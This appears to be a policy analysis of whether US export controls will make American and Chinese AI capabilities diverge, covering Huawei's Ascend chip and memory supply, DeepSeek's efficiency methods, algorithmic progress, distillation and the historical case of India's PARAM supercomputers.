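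There have been no B30A sales to test this forecast against, and the licensing terms of January 2026 exclude chips made only for China. The H200 provides an indirect test. Beijing did protect its chipmakers' customer base, as IFP expected, but it also kept out most of the American chips. A forecast based on the number of chips Washington might allow can therefore be far too high, even if its arithmetic is correct.

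American export controls could still become looser or stricter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement of the controls on chips and compute, and concludes that a policy between the two is more likely. Looser rules would probably change the balance of computing power quickly only if Beijing also let its companies buy the chips. Stricter enforcement does not need Beijing's consent, and it would threaten Chinese companies' access to smuggled and rented chips, which make up about half of the compute they can use.

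## Can a country cut off from the best chips make its own?

If the United States cut off smuggled and rented chips, Chinese developers would depend mostly on chips from Chinese companies. The largest is Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker that designs the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s (H100e). Trade figures suggest that smugglers brought in about 550,000 H100e in the same year, and Nvidia's licensed sales in its one substantial quarter came to 120,000 at most. Huawei has probably overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new compute inside China, although the trade figures miss some smuggling routes.

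### How export controls could help Chinese chipmakers

Critics argue that export controls protect Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's, even if they are worse. Huawei can then invest the revenue in better chips, and the developer's engineers help find and fix faults in Huawei's software. Beijing also has more reason to pay for chip factories when China can't rely on imports. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, concludes that the controls are speeding up China's progress while costing American companies the sales that pay for their research. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned in 2025 that "China is right behind us". Huang wanted to sell to China, but he also knew the competition better than most.

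State funding fits this argument fairly well. According to ITIF, China's government put 139 billion yuan into a chip investment fund in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. The 2024 round, the only one since the chip controls began in October 2022, was as large as the other two together. But the earlier rounds show that Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls, and it would presumably have continued without them.

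Sales have also moved as critics predicted. According to IDC figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, and Nvidia shipped 2.2 million. Huawei alone probably supplied more computing power than Nvidia. Nvidia could not legally sell China anything much faster than the H20, so its cards equaled at most about 330,000 H100e, while Huawei's 800,000 or so cards equaled about 550,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

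However, many of these chips were Chinese only in design. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, from TSMC in Taiwan in violation of export controls. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025 combined. The older 910B contains one die and the 910C contains two, so these chips needed roughly 2 million dies. The Taiwanese stock could in principle have supplied them all. Most of the memory came from South Korea. The sales boom is therefore better evidence that Huawei stockpiled foreign parts successfully than that China can replace them with its own.

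ITIF opposes broad bans on selling chips but supports controls on the machines that make them, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". China's ability to replace Nvidia depends largely on those machines.

### From a silicon wafer to a working chip

Chip factories use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

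These older machines can't print lines as close together as an advanced chip needs, so SMIC prints them in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Suppose the lines must be 40 nanometres apart but the machine can only print them 80 nanometres apart. It can print every other line in one pass and the rest in the next. Each extra pass takes more time on an expensive machine, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip.

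SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030, a level TSMC reached in 2020.

The next difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, the yield of a larger die is 0.7 raised to the power of its area in mm² divided by 137. That gives 35% for a 400 mm² die, 18% for a 665 mm² die and 12% for an 800 mm² die.

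Huawei appears to have designed around this problem. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. In this example, the smaller dies would double the yield. They also made the chip slower, at about 0.5 H100e, down from roughly 0.76 for the 910C. CFR says the lower speed may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, which is compatible with Epoch AI's explanation.

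Even so, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has replaced SMIC's output of dies as the main limit, according to Patel and colleagues. They expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else.

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins memory dies, stacks eight or more of them and connects them through thousands of tiny vertical holes. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is already good at making ordinary memory. Its share of world revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026). But South Korea's SK Hynix (50%) and Samsung (33%) and America's Micron (18%) had the entire HBM market, after rounding.

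Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, of which Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. The memory controls may therefore have limited Chinese production more than the ban on EUV machines has so far.

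The last manufacturing step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor dies and the memory close together on a base with very dense wiring. Chinese companies have decades of experience with packaging. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations even though SMIC's transistors will become only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. One faulty component can ruin the whole package, and losing a larger package costs more.

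### How much compute Huawei can produce

Epoch AI's forecast of September 2026 starts with the memory that Huawei can get and works out how many chips it can complete.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
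| Total | | 1.5 million |

Huawei is using the 950PR to get around the HBM shortage. The chip has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so Huawei intends it for prefill, where arithmetic matters more than bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were right about the shortage but did not expect Huawei to sell so many chips despite it.

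Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Only about one in six of Huawei's Ascend chips uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rest depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out during 2026.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100e) | Comparison with Nvidia |
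|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 4% of 23 million |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 0.5% of 23 million |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 1% of nearly 100 million |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | 11% of nearly 100 million |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

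The first and third rows most strongly support the claim that capabilities will diverge. If Huawei used up its foreign memory and relied on Chinese HBM, its output would hardly grow between 2026 and 2028, while Nvidia's would roughly quadruple, going from 26 to about 100 times Huawei's. If these were the only new chips on each side and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, China's lag would increase from about 14 months to about 20.

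The trend could change after 2028. The 2030 scenario assumes that China as a whole can process 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI compares the result with Nvidia's output in 2028, but Nvidia's output will probably grow in the following two years. If it quadrupled again, Huawei's share in 2030 would be 3% to 4%, about the same as in 2026, even with this optimistic forecast for Chinese memory.

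### Which assumptions matter most

If Huawei relies on HBM from Chinese factories, Nvidia is forecast to have almost 200 times as much total computing power in 2026. Nvidia would have about 73 times as much usable HBM and pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. In 2028 the forecast gap is about 100-fold, because Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM and about 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. As China's memory supply improves, its slower processors account for more of the gap.

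The ratio for memory depends mainly on how quickly CXMT switches factories to HBM. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 65% to 75% of the output, and Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers share the rest. If CXMT produced twice as much usable HBM, Huawei's output would double to about 2% of Nvidia's.

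The ratio for computing power depends on the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which will make up much of the company's output in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that each chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory and be slightly faster than the present Rubin. Early reports put the memory at a terabyte. With that much memory and twice Rubin's speed, the chip would have about half as much computing power per gigabyte as Epoch AI assumes. Because Nvidia's memory supply is also limited, the company would then produce roughly half as much computing power in total, and the gap with Huawei would be nearer 50-fold. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap is still more than 20-fold.

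CFR reached a similar conclusion without modelling memory. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice what the most optimistic public estimates implied, and still put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both forecasts rely on the two companies' published plans, so any error in those plans would affect both. Both also leave out other manufacturers. The United States has other chip designers, including Google. China has several other manufacturers, but some of their chips are much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E has less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth.

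News since September is mixed. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) finds that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei has not named the source of the memory in its newest chips. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high for 2026, unless Huawei has a supplier outsiders don't know about. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, and that smugglers bring it through Hong Kong using decoy processors.

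Prices also suggest a severe shortage. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). This weakens part of the substitution argument, because if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China raises Huawei's prices and profits but does not immediately increase its output. The profits can pay for new factories, but those take years to build.

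*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. Huawei engineers will also present a five-layer HBM design at a leading chip conference in February 2027. As 李 notes, the conference accepts only results from physical chips, but a working sample is still a long way from mass production.

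### Getting more out of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips, which together are about as fast as 290 Nvidia H100s. An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s is about as fast as 160 H100s. Huawei's system is faster, but it needs more than five times as many chips.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a fast connection. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system. Messages between distant chips share links that can become congested. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed, but the connection to other racks is nine times slower.

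Huawei's arrangement suits models made of many "experts", separate sets of parameters, only a few of which are used for each token. A developer can spread the experts over thousands of chips, so that each chip stores and runs only a small part of the model. The chips exchange many messages, but each message is very short, so Huawei's slower links matter less. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the full system performs on other work.

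Larger systems also do not increase the supply of chips. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 will provide about 3% of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, compared with 1% of the computing power. Huawei's 950DT offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at the American price if the 950DT costs $20,000, but little more than half as much if it costs $37,000.

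In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a design it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. Huawei reports that its first phone processor of this kind, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

A large AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. If 70% of small dies work, about half of all two-layer stacks will contain two good ones. If only 12% of large dies work, about 1% of stacks will. Manufacturers can avoid some of this waste by testing dies before joining them, but not when they bond whole wafers together. Heat is also a bigger problem for AI chips, which use hundreds of watts, compared with about ten for a phone processor.

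Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly intends to stack chips made with a 1.6-nanometre process in 2028. Still, stacking is one route the export controls leave mostly open, because China can import nearly all the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned 45% of its revenue from China at the end of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

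China is also trying to build its own advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030. In The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, James Sanders of CNAS predicts that China will probably develop a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. Going from a working machine to mass production could take years. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2019. China may need less time because it knows the method works, but a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely to affect which country has more compute until well into the 2030s.

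### Which models have developers trained on Chinese chips?

Few well-known models have been trained entirely on Chinese chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined, released between 2017 and 2024, were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. A year later iFlytek released Spark X1, a reasoning model trained the same way. Huawei has also trained language models on its own chips, but as of mid-2025 its published training runs had used only several thousand chips.

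DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips shows how difficult it can be to switch from Nvidia. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The chips in a training run have to work in step, so a software fault on a few of them can stop all of them, but such faults are less disruptive to inference.

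Huawei's software, CANN, is prone to faults and more than ten years younger than Nvidia's CUDA, according to Blablová and Rahman. Good software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced almost five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another.

Critics of the controls are most likely to be right about software. Chinese developers now have a strong reason to help improve Huawei's CANN software, which doesn't require EUV machines or HBM. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes models that developers have begun to optimise for Chinese chips. Epoch AI thinks this cooperation is still at an early stage but could make Huawei's chips more useful than their specifications suggest.

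So far, Chinese developers have replaced Nvidia chips mainly in inference. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese ones to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 production. These would give DeepSeek about 81,000 H100e, roughly four times the Nvidia computing power it reportedly owns, and free more of its Nvidia chips for training.

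### India's PARAM supercomputers

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1986 that India wanted one of the latest models, such as a Cray, and objected to American demands to operate the machine and inspect it without warning. The United States refused to sell the machine India wanted and later approved only a less powerful one.

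India's government responded to the denial by founding the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build a substitute, a computer that could perform more than a billion operations a second by running many processors in parallel. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* records that the centre delivered the PARAM 8000 about three years later, in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

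PARAM did not become much of a competitor. In its first years C-DAC sold 30 machines, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. By then more advanced Crays were on sale in India. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, suspected that the United States had relaxed its policy to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing. Some Americans now hope that selling Nvidia chips to China will hold Huawei back in the same way. Beijing seems to share Bhatkar's worry, since it has limited how many of these chips Chinese companies may buy.

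PARAM also depended on foreign technology more than it seemed to. The PARAM 8000 used British processors. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* describes later models with processors from the American companies Sun and IBM, and even the communications chip that C-DAC designed came from a foreign factory. India could get around the ban on a finished computer because it could still buy the parts. Huawei also relied on foreign parts while its supply of Taiwanese dies and Korean memory lasted, and like PARAM, it links many weaker processors to compete with stronger ones. But the United States now restricts both the parts and the machines that make them, so China has to replace far more of the supply chain than India did.

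China has much more money and a far larger market than India had, so it is more likely to produce a true competitor eventually. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times. But it cannot yet make enough chips for its customers in China, so each Ascend chip it exports leaves fewer for Chinese developers.

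## Can more efficient methods make up for fewer chips?

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model about as good as leading American models such as GPT-4o, and said it cost only $5.6 million to train. The figure became the best-known evidence that a country with good methods does not need many chips. V3 was cheap to train, but the figure covers much less than people often assume.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The total leaves out earlier research and test runs. If the final training used a fifth of the project's compute, the highest share Cunningham suggests, the whole project would have cost about $28 million at the same rent. Buying the cluster's 2,048 chips would have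 cost about $50 million, at $25,000 each.

The main training run took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). That is roughly 1/150 of the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released seven months later.

### How V3 saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, and a small router scores them for every token and selects the top eight. If the router kept selecting the same experts, the chips holding the others would sit idle, so after each training step DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

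A model that used all 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token. But it would also perform better, so the reduction in compute for the same performance is much smaller than 18-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that sparse experts halve the compute needed for the same performance.

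DeepSeek also reduced the memory that V3 uses when it generates text. A language model normally stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this cuts the memory needed for these numbers by up to 93.3%. The technique helps inference more than training, and it is especially useful in a country short of high-bandwidth memory.

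DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for much of the arithmetic in training. An H800 can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which also take up half the memory. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the model, so DeepSeek kept more precise numbers for the most sensitive steps. It also arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which avoided most of the delay from the H800's slow links.

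### What later Chinese models added

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3 further in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at about $294,000, a twentieth of the figure for V3. In September 2025 it introduced a form of attention that uses a limited selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them, so processing long documents takes much less computation.

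Other Chinese developers made their models sparser, with Meituan's LongCat 2.0 using 3% of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5% for V3. But they also used more compute. Cunningham estimates that LongCat 2.0 took about three times as many operations as V3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 about seven times as many. Leading Chinese developers evidently don't think better methods let them stop adding chips.

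### How fast methods improve

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year, according to Ho and colleagues. They combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score a year later with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute.

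The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k, and the three families of Meta models give different values for k. One family implies fourfold progress a year and another twentyfold, and the full range is from no progress to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, better methods account for slightly more than half of the yearly improvement in the best models.

Experiments with small models suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the published methods and public text collections of different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. These gains should be equally available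 in China, because anyone can download the text and read the papers. The experiments do not cover private data, private methods, or the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (the initial training on text).

The pace may also have changed recently. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

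### Frontier models with less than 10²⁶ operations

The best recent evidence that methods can matter more than the size of a training run comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023 and wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

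That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra even higher, at about 9.4×10²⁶. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the totals include reinforcement learning. But "most" leaves room for important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

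Even so, Chinese developers could reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and DeepSeek's reported 20,000 Hopper-class chips could do it in less than five months. Training Kimi K3 took about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, and by the lag formula a fourfold gap corresponds to a lag of only about six months. So the final training run is probably not the main constraint on the best Chinese developers.

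Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. According to 机器之心, this is because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A Chinese developer also cannot simply match Anthropic's model by using the same 10²⁶ operations, because Anthropic keeps many of its methods private. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer still using December 2024 methods in December 2026 would need 36 times as much compute, or 3.6×10²⁷ operations, to get the same model. Kaplan's figures therefore imply that the largest training run is less likely to produce the best model, and that access to the newest methods matters more. If having more chips helps a developer find those methods first, a chip shortage can still lead to weaker models.

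### Better methods also help the side with more chips

DeepSeek published most of the techniques behind V3, so an American company with ten times as many chips could use them too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps developers with large budgets as well as those with small ones.

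The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the companies that had spent $1,000 could spend the same amount on something more difficult.

Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower, neither adds any chips, and both improve their methods sixfold a year. Their effective compute, measured in multiples of the follower's present amount, then grows like this:

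| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 1 |
| After one year | 60 | 6 |
| After two years | 360 | 36 |

If a new capability requires 30 units, the leader reaches it in about seven months and the follower in about 23. The follower gets there without buying more chips, which is the access effect. By then the leader has about 300 units and has moved on to other capabilities. Shared progress in methods leaves the gap at tenfold throughout.

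For some purposes, only the access effect matters. A government that wants a model good enough to translate documents will eventually be able to train one with very few chips. But if it wants a model that finds software flaws before a rival's model does, it needs to stay close to the frontier.

Some improvements help the follower more than the leader. Compressing the attention memory helps a developer more if it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, and hiding communication delays helps more if its chips have slow links. Chinese developers have good reason to concentrate on such techniques, which can recover part of what the export controls take away. But most of these techniques also make unrestricted chips more productive.

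### Do the gains appear only in large training runs?

The table is based on the assumption that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption, starting from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the innovations they tested made the model less than 10 times as efficient. Adding others from the literature brought the total gain to less than 100 times.

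The likely explanation is that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves more compute at larger scales. They compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. At a fairly high loss, which even small models can reach, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. At a lower loss it needed 29 times less, and extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 gave a figure of about 350 times less. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

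If this is right, algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm has no further effect until a developer has enough training compute to use it. A country with a fixed stock of chips would then benefit less and less from new methods, and capabilities would diverge even if every method were public.

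However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from their largest model, which had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses for each token. The effect may also be modest for a gap the size of China's. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example where sparse experts cut the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. If the saving grew by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer with a tenth of the compute would lose only a factor of 1.3 in efficiency. That would add about a month to its lag if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The effect matters far more for a country that can train only very small models.

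A developer that can run only small experiments also risks choosing the wrong method for its large run. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later studies traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small models used in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

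Once someone has found a method that works, others can use it without repeating the experiments, as DeepSeek did when it built its models on the published transformer design. Having more compute for research therefore gives a lasting advantage only if the leader keeps its results secret or finds new ones faster than the old ones spread.

### Will small budgets catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the diminishing returns to compute will eventually bring the performance of cheap and expensive models close together. They describe the loss of a well-designed model as

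loss = 1,070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. The loss is 1.84 with 10²⁵ operations and 1.80 with 10²⁶.

The paper then compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. Under the paper's formula, the difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader then has more than 300,000 times as much compute.

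In the same model, the small developer falls further behind the leader in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the small developer's about fourfold. The small developer therefore needs more than 19 years to reach the loss that the leader reached after ten, a lag of over nine years that keeps growing. Which measure matters depends on whether a small difference in loss makes a large difference to what a model can do.

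A lead in compute may still matter on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 67% of the time, while one that gets 95% right does so only 36% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found in their own calculations that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. This favours the country with more compute as developers move from chatbots to agents.

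The evidence from real models is mixed. The authors found that the gap in test scores between models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best models at any price had narrowed quickly. This shows that good models soon become cheap to run, but it is little evidence of who can train them. For training, the authors used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing, but they considered the data inconclusive.

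Their argument also applies mainly to models that imitate human text. They are unsure about reinforcement learning and synthetic data, through which a model can learn skills not found in human text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, according to 机器之心, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. This suggests that a leader could still pull ahead in later training even if pretraining converged.

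### Learning from the leader's models

A developer can save much of the cost of that later training through distillation. It sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the reasoning that led to them, the new model can learn how to break a problem into steps and check its work. The developer does not get the strong model's parameters or find out how that model was trained. It also needs a good base model, because a few hundred thousand examples cannot replace pretraining on trillions of tokens.

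DeepSeek used the technique with its own models. It trained V3 on answers from a model in its R1 series, and this improved V3's reasoning. All of V3's training after pretraining on text took only 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. That figure excludes the chip-hours used for the R1-series teacher. When the teacher belongs to another company, that company has already run the failed experiments and reinforcement learning behind the teacher's answers.

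On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that, in talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

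Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits DeepSeek's V3 better, because the model's sparse experts, compressed memory and 8-bit training did not come from another model's answers. The newest reasoning models are harder to judge because their developers have little reason to disclose which outputs they trained on.

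Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly improvement excludes distillation, because they removed distilled models from their data. A follower can therefore benefit from distillation in addition to that improvement. Unlike most improvements in method, distillation helps the follower much more than the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from.

Distillation is also limited because developers can start only once they have access to the teacher model, and American companies do not release their best models immediately. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 6.9 points higher on its capability index than Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. A Chinese developer that distilled Fable 5.2 would be learning from a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. The developer could then use reinforcement learning to overtake Fable 5.2 on some tasks, but it would need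 its own chips to do that.

Distillation therefore works best for keeping a lag short. Each new American model gives Chinese developers new material to learn from, so distillation can offset some of the effect of a growing difference in chips. But American companies can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or keeping a model for internal use. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, such measures could lengthen its lag even if the number of chips it can buy stays the same.

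## Have American and Chinese AI capabilities diverged?

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones since 2023, but the lag has not grown steadily. Most test-based estimates since the start of 2025 put it between four and eight months. Tencent and Alibaba announced slowdowns in November 2026 that may mark a change, but the announcements are too recent for any test to show the effect.

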